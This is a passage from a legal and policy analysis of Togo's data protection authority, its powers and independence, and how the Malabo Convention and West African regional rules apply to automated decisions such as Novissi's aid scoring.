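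The authority launched on 28 March 2025, almost five years and five months after the law, according to press reports. No official notice confirming the date appears to be public. Jumelages-partenariats' *Togo/ Digital* (2025) reports that the IPDCP had become operational a few months earlier, which would still be about five years after the law. An undated profile by Data Protection Africa still describes the authority as not yet established.

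The law makes the IPDCP an independent administrative authority, as the Malabo Convention requires. Its board has ten members. The president of the republic names three, and the director of ANCy, the cybersecurity agency, is automatically a member. The National Assembly, the Senate, the employers' council, the council of judges, the bar and the national human rights commission each supply one. The president chooses the chair from among the members, and the chair's vote breaks ties.

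Four of the ten members therefore come from the executive or an agency that answers to ministers. If the chair is one of them, they need only one more vote to win, and a deputy or senator from the governing party could provide it. A non-voting commissioner appointed by the prime minister also attends every meeting to explain the government's policies and reasons. That may help the board understand a system, but members must also discuss complaints against ministries in front of the government's representative.

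The law offers members some protection. Nobody can dismiss them during their three-year term, and they may not serve in the government or run technology companies. But they can serve a second term, which gives them a reason to keep on good terms with whoever nominates them, and everyone except the chair may hold another job. The current chair, Bédiani Béléi, is a lieutenant colonel, so his handling of police and military systems is a useful test of the authority's independence, though his rank does not prove bias.

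On paper, the authority has considerable power to investigate AI. Under Article 68, its staff may examine computer programs and data, demand a readable account of how processing works, and bring in outside experts. The staff could test a model like Novissi's on sample households instead of relying on a ministry's description.

Its sanctions are weaker. The IPDCP must first order a controller to stop a breach. If the controller ignores the order, the IPDCP can fine it up to 100 million CFA francs or withdraw its authorisation. In an emergency, the IPDCP can suspend processing for up to three months, or order changes and charge the controller up to 5 million francs a day until it makes them.

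The state is exempt from the daily charge but not from the ordinary fine. Fining a ministry, however, mostly transfers money within the public sector, with a share going to the IPDCP's own budget. Suspension is a more serious threat, since a ministry that loses its aid system for three months has to explain why, but it is hard to use because families waiting for payments would also suffer. Any controller can appeal to the Supreme Court.

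### What the IPDCP has done since 2025

The authority spent most of its first year on public education and contacts with other institutions. It began with a public awareness campaign and, in the second quarter, made a study visit to Senegal's data protection authority (CDP, 2025). In October it discussed cooperation with the human rights commission (L'Émissaire, *Protection of personal data in Togo*). It then ran a campaign with ANCy that taught about 3,000 young people to protect their data (Togo First, *Togo Trains 3,000 Youth in Online Safety and Data Protection*, 2025).

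The authority took its most concrete regulatory step in March 2026, when it opened an online procedure for registering video surveillance systems. Individuals, companies and government agencies must all use it, according to Togo First's *Togo adds video surveillance registration to public services platform* (2026). A register of cameras could become a good starting point for overseeing AI. Facial recognition software uses biometric data, so adding it to a registered camera should trigger the stricter authorisation procedure. If the police use the software for public security, however, Article 9 may require only an opinion.

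In July the IPDCP took part in a compliance forum whose themes included data protection as a competitive advantage, allAfrica reported. In November Béléi warned against online campaigns, some offering rewards, to identify and expose people for their opinions. Offenders risk up to five years in prison and a fine of 20 million francs, according to allAfrica.

No sanction by the IPDCP appears to be public. The authority is young and may have chosen to educate before punishing. The law requires it to publish its authorisations and opinions and to report every year to the president, the prime minister and parliament. Those documents would be better evidence of its work than its events. The Senegalese authority, for example, reported handling 96 files, including 73 declarations, in the same quarter as the Togolese visit.

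The roadmap that the IPDCP presented on 29 October 2026 covers biometric data, transfers abroad, hosting and training. According to République Togolaise, Togo already requires prior authorisation to collect biometric data on a large scale or to send data outside ECOWAS. In the 2019 law, however, Article 8 covers biometric data on any scale, and every other country counts as foreign, including those in ECOWAS. Under that law, organisations ordinarily inform the IPDCP of a transfer and receive an opinion, and they need authorisation only if the destination country lacks adequate protection. République Togolaise may have simplified the rules, or the IPDCP may be applying them in its own way. The IPDCP should publish which is the case, because a hospital that scans a few hundred fingerprints needs to know whether to apply for authorisation.

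The authority also wants the administration's sensitive data stored on servers in Togo or another trusted African country, and calls for investment in an African cloud. Local servers could make inspection easier, but they would not necessarily prevent foreign governments from obtaining the data. As Awesso pointed out in 2020, American law can require American companies to hand over data wherever they store it. That could include data on a server in Lomé run by an American company.

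Béléi said that people discussed data protection as a privacy question ten years ago, and that it is now about "power and the survival of states". Keeping Togolese data away from foreign powers is a reasonable aim, but it would not help an applicant whom Togo's own government had scored wrongly.

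## The Malabo Convention and common rules for West Africa

An applicant whom Novissi's model scored wrongly has a weak case under Togo's data protection law but, in theory, a better one under the Malabo Convention. The African Union (2014) adopted the convention in Malabo, Equatorial Guinea, on 27 June 2014. It binds only states that ratify or accede to it, and Togo did so in 2021.

### What the treaty obliges a state to do

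The treaty covers electronic commerce, personal data and cybersecurity, including cybercrime. On personal data, a state must pass a law that protects people's rights and punishes violations of privacy (Article 8). It must also set up an independent authority that can audit data controllers, fine them and stop their processing in an emergency (Articles 11 and 12). People must be able to see the data about them, correct it and object to its use.

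On cybersecurity, the convention requires a state to adopt a national policy, identify its most sensitive sectors and make a public body responsible for responding to incidents (Articles 24 to 27). Under Article 29, states must criminalize acts such as breaking into a system or fraudulently altering data. They must also require technology vendors to have independent experts test their products for vulnerabilities and to tell customers about any that are found. That duty would cover AI software sold to a ministry, though probably only its security flaws and not any unfair scores it produces.

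Article 25(3) of the Malabo Convention forbids cybersecurity measures that infringe freedom of expression, privacy or the right to a fair hearing. Critics of Togo's vague speech offences can cite this treaty provision.

### Nine years to fifteen ratifications

The treaty needed 15 ratifications to take effect. An African Union (2024) status list dated 8 July shows that Senegal deposited the first in August 2016 and Mauritania the fifteenth on 9 May 2023. The treaty took effect 30 days later, on 8 June 2023.

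Togo signed the convention on 2 April 2019. Parliament authorised ratification in June 2021, the state ratified on 30 September, and the African Union received the document on 19 October, which made Togo the eleventh party. Only this last step counts towards the 15. Benin's parliament approved ratification in January 2024. *Benin Ratifies Malabo Convention on Cybersecurity* (Quenum, 2024) reported this as ratification, but the July list still shows no ratification by Benin.

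Sixteen of the African Union's 55 members had ratified by then. Chatham House's *The AU took important action on cybersecurity at its 2024 summit* (2024) argues that the absence of Nigeria, South Africa, Kenya, Egypt and other large states limits the treaty's credibility. The Democratic Republic of Congo ratified on 27 June 2025, according to Droit-Numérique.cd's *News-Juritech* (2025). Of Togo's three neighbours, only Ghana was a party in July 2024, so the treaty did little for data crossing into Benin or Burkina Faso.

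### What ratification added to Togolese law

Togo had cybersecurity and data protection laws before it ratified the Malabo Convention. Much of its 2019 data protection law follows the treaty almost word for word, including the definition of a data controller and the three procedures for permission. Ratification therefore changed little in Togolese law, but it made the commitments harder to abandon, since a state must give a year's notice to withdraw. Under Article 11(8), Togo also promised to give its data protection authority the staff, equipment and money it needs.

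The treaty helps explain the apparent drafting error in Article 5 of the 2019 law, as the Journal officiel de la République togolaise printed it. The treaty's matching clause, Article 10(1)(a), exempts from the three procedures only what the treaty does not cover, such as household files. Togo's drafters almost certainly copied the clause and got the number wrong.

The Malabo Convention has no exemption for controllers with a data protection officer, so Togo seems to have added this one itself. Article 10(4) requires authorisation for biometric processing whether or not the controller has such an officer. A ministry that appointed one and skipped authorisation could obey Togolese law while putting Togo in breach of the treaty.

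Togo probably complies with the letter of the treaty on the independence of the data authority. Article 11 bars government ministers from membership and forbids members to take instructions from any other authority, but it lets each state decide the composition of the board. The authority created by Article 1 of the 2019 law can therefore include the president's three nominees and the director of ANCy, the cybersecurity agency, who answers to two ministries but is not a minister. It would be hard to prove that the director voted on instructions, and he might know what his ministers wanted without being told.

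The two texts differ more on automated decisions. Article 27 of the Togolese law covers only decisions with legal effects, and makes exceptions for contracts and granted requests. Article 14(5) of the treaty also covers a decision that "significantly affects" a person "to a substantial degree", and it lists no exceptions. Under the treaty, the government could not avoid this rule by arguing that emergency aid was a gift nobody had a right to, because losing a cash payment during a pandemic plainly affects a poor family.

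The government could reply that phone records fall outside Article 14, because the article is headed "Specific principles for the processing of sensitive data". But the relevant paragraph refers to data in general, and the treaty's definition of sensitive data includes "social measures", which might well cover welfare. The applicant has the stronger argument, though she would still have to show that no official had played a real part in the decision.

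Togo's 2018 law also gives the police more freedom than the treaty provides for. Under Article 31(3) of the treaty, an investigating judge can order the recording of communications in real time, whereas Article 44 of the Togolese law lets a police investigator do so under a prosecutor's control. The government could answer that the treaty requires states to give judges this power but does not forbid giving it to others. That reading is possible, but it fits poorly with the treaty's promise to protect privacy.

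### Who can enforce it

The Malabo Convention gives no one the power to compel a state to comply. Under Article 34, states settle disputes by negotiation and, if that fails, by mediation or other peaceful means. No court is given the power to decide, and individuals have no right to complain. Article 32 provides for a monitoring mechanism that reports on each state's progress, so the main sanction is the embarrassment of a poor report. When the treaty was about to take effect, Data Protection Africa listed the lack of enforcement among the main criticisms of it.

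Togo's record shows that this creates little pressure. The treaty requires every party to have a data protection authority, but Togo's IPDCP launched only in March 2025, nearly 22 months after the treaty entered into force. Togo could say that the treaty sets no deadline. Another state could have raised the matter, but it would have gained nothing, and several parties may have had gaps in their own compliance.

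The applicant could instead ask a Togolese court to apply Article 14(5) directly. The wording helps her, because most of the treaty requires states to pass laws, but this paragraph limits what may be done to a person. She would still need a judge willing to apply a treaty against the government. She could also go to the ECOWAS court, which ruled against Togo over internet shutdowns, but she would probably have to argue that Togo violated her human rights and not just the Malabo Convention.

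### The Lomé summit and the cybersecurity centre

Togo began urging other states to ratify the convention five months after joining it. On 23 and 24 March 2022, it hosted Africa's first summit on cybersecurity with the UN Economic Commission for Africa (UNECA). President Faure Gnassingbé told the other governments that ratification would improve cooperation on protecting personal and state data, according to UNECA's *In Lomé, leaders commit to tackle cybercrime and enhance digital safety* (2022). The summit's Lomé Declaration calls on African Union members to sign and ratify the treaty. ITWeb Africa's *Africa commits to Lomé Declaration on Cybersecurity* reports that 28 governments backed the declaration, while LuxDev's *Renforcement de la cybersécurité au Togo (TogoCyber +)* (2026) counts 29 signatories.

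Few of them followed through quickly. The African Union's list shows six new signatures but only three ratifications between the summit and July 2024, by Côte d'Ivoire, Mauritania, and São Tomé and Príncipe. The first two completed the 15 ratifications the treaty needed, so the summit may have helped bring it into force, though it is hard to know whether they would have ratified anyway.

Lawson spoke at the summit about Togo's ambition to become a major digital hub, which she said depended on trained and creative people. She raised this ambition again in August 2022, when Togo and UNECA signed an agreement to set up an African cybersecurity centre in Lomé. The centre was to support national agencies, help governments and police deal with threats, and provide specialised research. According to UNECA's *Republic of Togo and the United Nations Economic Commission for Africa sign* (2022), Lawson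 said she wanted to "showcase" Togo's partnership with the private sector to inspire other countries. She was promoting how Togo ran its cybersecurity services more than its laws. The announcement also listed the IPDCP among the bodies Togo had already established, although the IPDCP did not open until more than two years later.

The centre does not appear to be operating yet. The plan seems to continue under the name Africa Cyber Hub, which LuxDev's *Strengthening cybersecurity in Togo (TogoCyber+)* still calls a "future" regional hub. Luxembourg is providing €14 million for a project that runs from 30 July 2026 to 29 July 2031 and will help set up the hub. A private partner is to build and run it before handing it over to Togo. Like Cyber Defense Africa, the hub would rely on a partner to pass on its skills, so it would be sensible to assess how well Asseco has done this before choosing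 the new partner.

At another cybersecurity event in Lomé, on 19 November 2026, Lawson came closer to the precondition argument than she had before. She said that Togo's digital transformation would succeed only if citizens, companies and partners trusted the services, and called cybersecurity one of the foundations of modernisation. She urged public bodies to build security and data protection into every stage of their projects, according to AKPA (2026), in *Togo Cyber Arena*. These remarks support the premise about acceptance, which her account of Novissi in 2022 did not. But she was describing good practice in digital services generally, and the reported remarks mention neither AI nor the two laws. She also said that digital trust has to be built and cannot be decreed, which suggests that passing a statute or joining a treaty would not be enough to create it.

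### Why Lawson wants regional rules for AI

In Cotonou in November 2025, Lawson made a case for regional rules that starts from cost. Dossavi reported that she said "No country will fund an AI data center alone" and proposed a shared cluster of computers for the region. The claim may be too strong for Nigeria, with its much larger economy, but it is reasonable for Togo, where even the new conventional data centre had World Bank support.

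Even with that centre, a cluster is still needed, because training large AI models takes far more specialised computing power than hosting websites and databases. But the centre may cover many of the government's ordinary needs. Togo First's *Togo’s SIN, ST DIGITAL to launch private cloud services* describes plans to offer cloud and AI services there and to keep local companies' data in Togo. A ministry that only wants to run a small model on its own records might never need the regional cluster.

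Her other concern, the lack of a common standard for data sharing, would become a practical problem if the region shared a cluster. If the cluster were in Accra, Article 28 of Togo's 2019 data protection law would normally allow a Togolese hospital to send patient records there only if Ghana protected them sufficiently, and the hospital would first have to inform the IPDCP and receive its opinion. If the cluster were in Lomé, Article 31 would require the IPDCP to check the protection given to foreign data before anyone processed it. The IPDCP is a young authority and could spend much of its time on these checks. Common rules would let it rely on work other authorities had already done.

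They would also need to settle where people can complain. If a model running in Accra wrongly denied aid to a Togolese family, the IPDCP could question the ministry in Lomé, but it would need Ghana's help to inspect the computers there. A standard that only made data easier to move would leave that family worse off than under the present rules.

### The Cotonou Declaration

Ministers from Togo and more than a dozen other countries adopted the Cotonou Declaration on 18 November 2025. According to the World Bank's *Regional Summit on Digital Transformation in Western and Central Africa* (2025), the declaration commits them to adopt harmonised frameworks for data protection, cybersecurity and AI by 2028. By then, regional data centres are also to host at least 40% of critical government data, and three regional centres of excellence in AI are to be fully operational. Half of citizens should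 have a secure digital identity.

Under one commitment in the declaration, a data breach in one state counts as an attack on the whole regional community, but the declaration does not specify what the other states must do in response. It provides for a public dashboard, an annual forum and yearly progress reports, but sets no penalty for states that miss the targets.

The declaration links rules to trust more directly than Lawson did in Cotonou, promising stronger data protection and AI governance to "build trust and safeguard rights". But it sets the same deadline, 2028, for the harmonised frameworks and for at least ten countries to have AI programmes in priority sectors. A government could therefore run an AI system for two years without the rules and still meet both targets.

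### The revised ECOWAS data protection act

ECOWAS adopted a common data protection act in 2010, but member states applied it unevenly. Lukanda, in *ECOWAS Strengthens Its Data Protection Framework*, traces the act to a 1995 European directive that is now obsolete. ECOWAS began a workshop on revising the act in July 2024. The ECOWAS Parliament gave a favourable opinion on 15 May 2026, according to allAfrica's *West Africa*. The heads of state adopted the revised act on 19 July 2026 in Lungi, Sierra Leone.

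Lukanda writes that the new act strengthens the independence of national authorities and introduces duties to report data breaches. It also eases data transfers within ECOWAS through standard contracts and sets stricter conditions for sending data outside Africa. Individuals gain rights comparable to erasure and to portability, which is the right to take their data to another provider. Togo's 2019 law already has a right to erasure, but its chapter on individual rights does not include portability.

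The act could supply much of the common standard that Lawson asked for, at least for personal data. However, countries still have to implement it, and much went wrong at that stage with the 2010 act. The new act also covers a smaller area than the Cotonou Declaration. Burkina Faso and Niger adopted the declaration, but both left ECOWAS in January 2025.

### A treaty older than today's AI

The Malabo Convention does not mention artificial intelligence. When the Democratic Republic of Congo ratified it in 2025, Droit-Numérique.cd asked whether a text from 2014 could meet the challenges of AI and connected devices. The treaty regulates what people do with personal data, whatever technology they use, so its rules on purpose, accuracy and linked files apply to a machine learning model as much as to a spreadsheet. Article 14(5) describes a system like Novissi's quite well.

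This reply works only for AI that uses personal data. Novissi used satellite images to select 100 cantons for rural payments. A poor family outside those cantons lost its chance of a payment, but the model used no data about that family, so the treaty probably does not protect it. The treaty also does not require anyone to test a model for errors before using it on the public, or give people a right to have an official reconsider a decision.

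Data Protection Africa recommended in 2023 that the African Union Commission write guidelines for states and plan how to fill the treaty's gaps, including on human rights in the use of AI. No formal amendment on AI appears to be public. Any party can propose one under Article 37. If the African Union's Assembly adopted it, the amendment would enter into force under the same rule as the treaty, which needed 15 ratifications. Those ratifications took nine years, whereas ECOWAS went from its first workshop to a revised act in two years.

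Guidelines would be quicker, though states could ignore them. National law is probably the fastest route for Togo, which may well have to amend its 2019 law to apply the new ECOWAS act. The same bill could extend Article 27 to decisions that significantly affect a person, as the Malabo Convention already requires.
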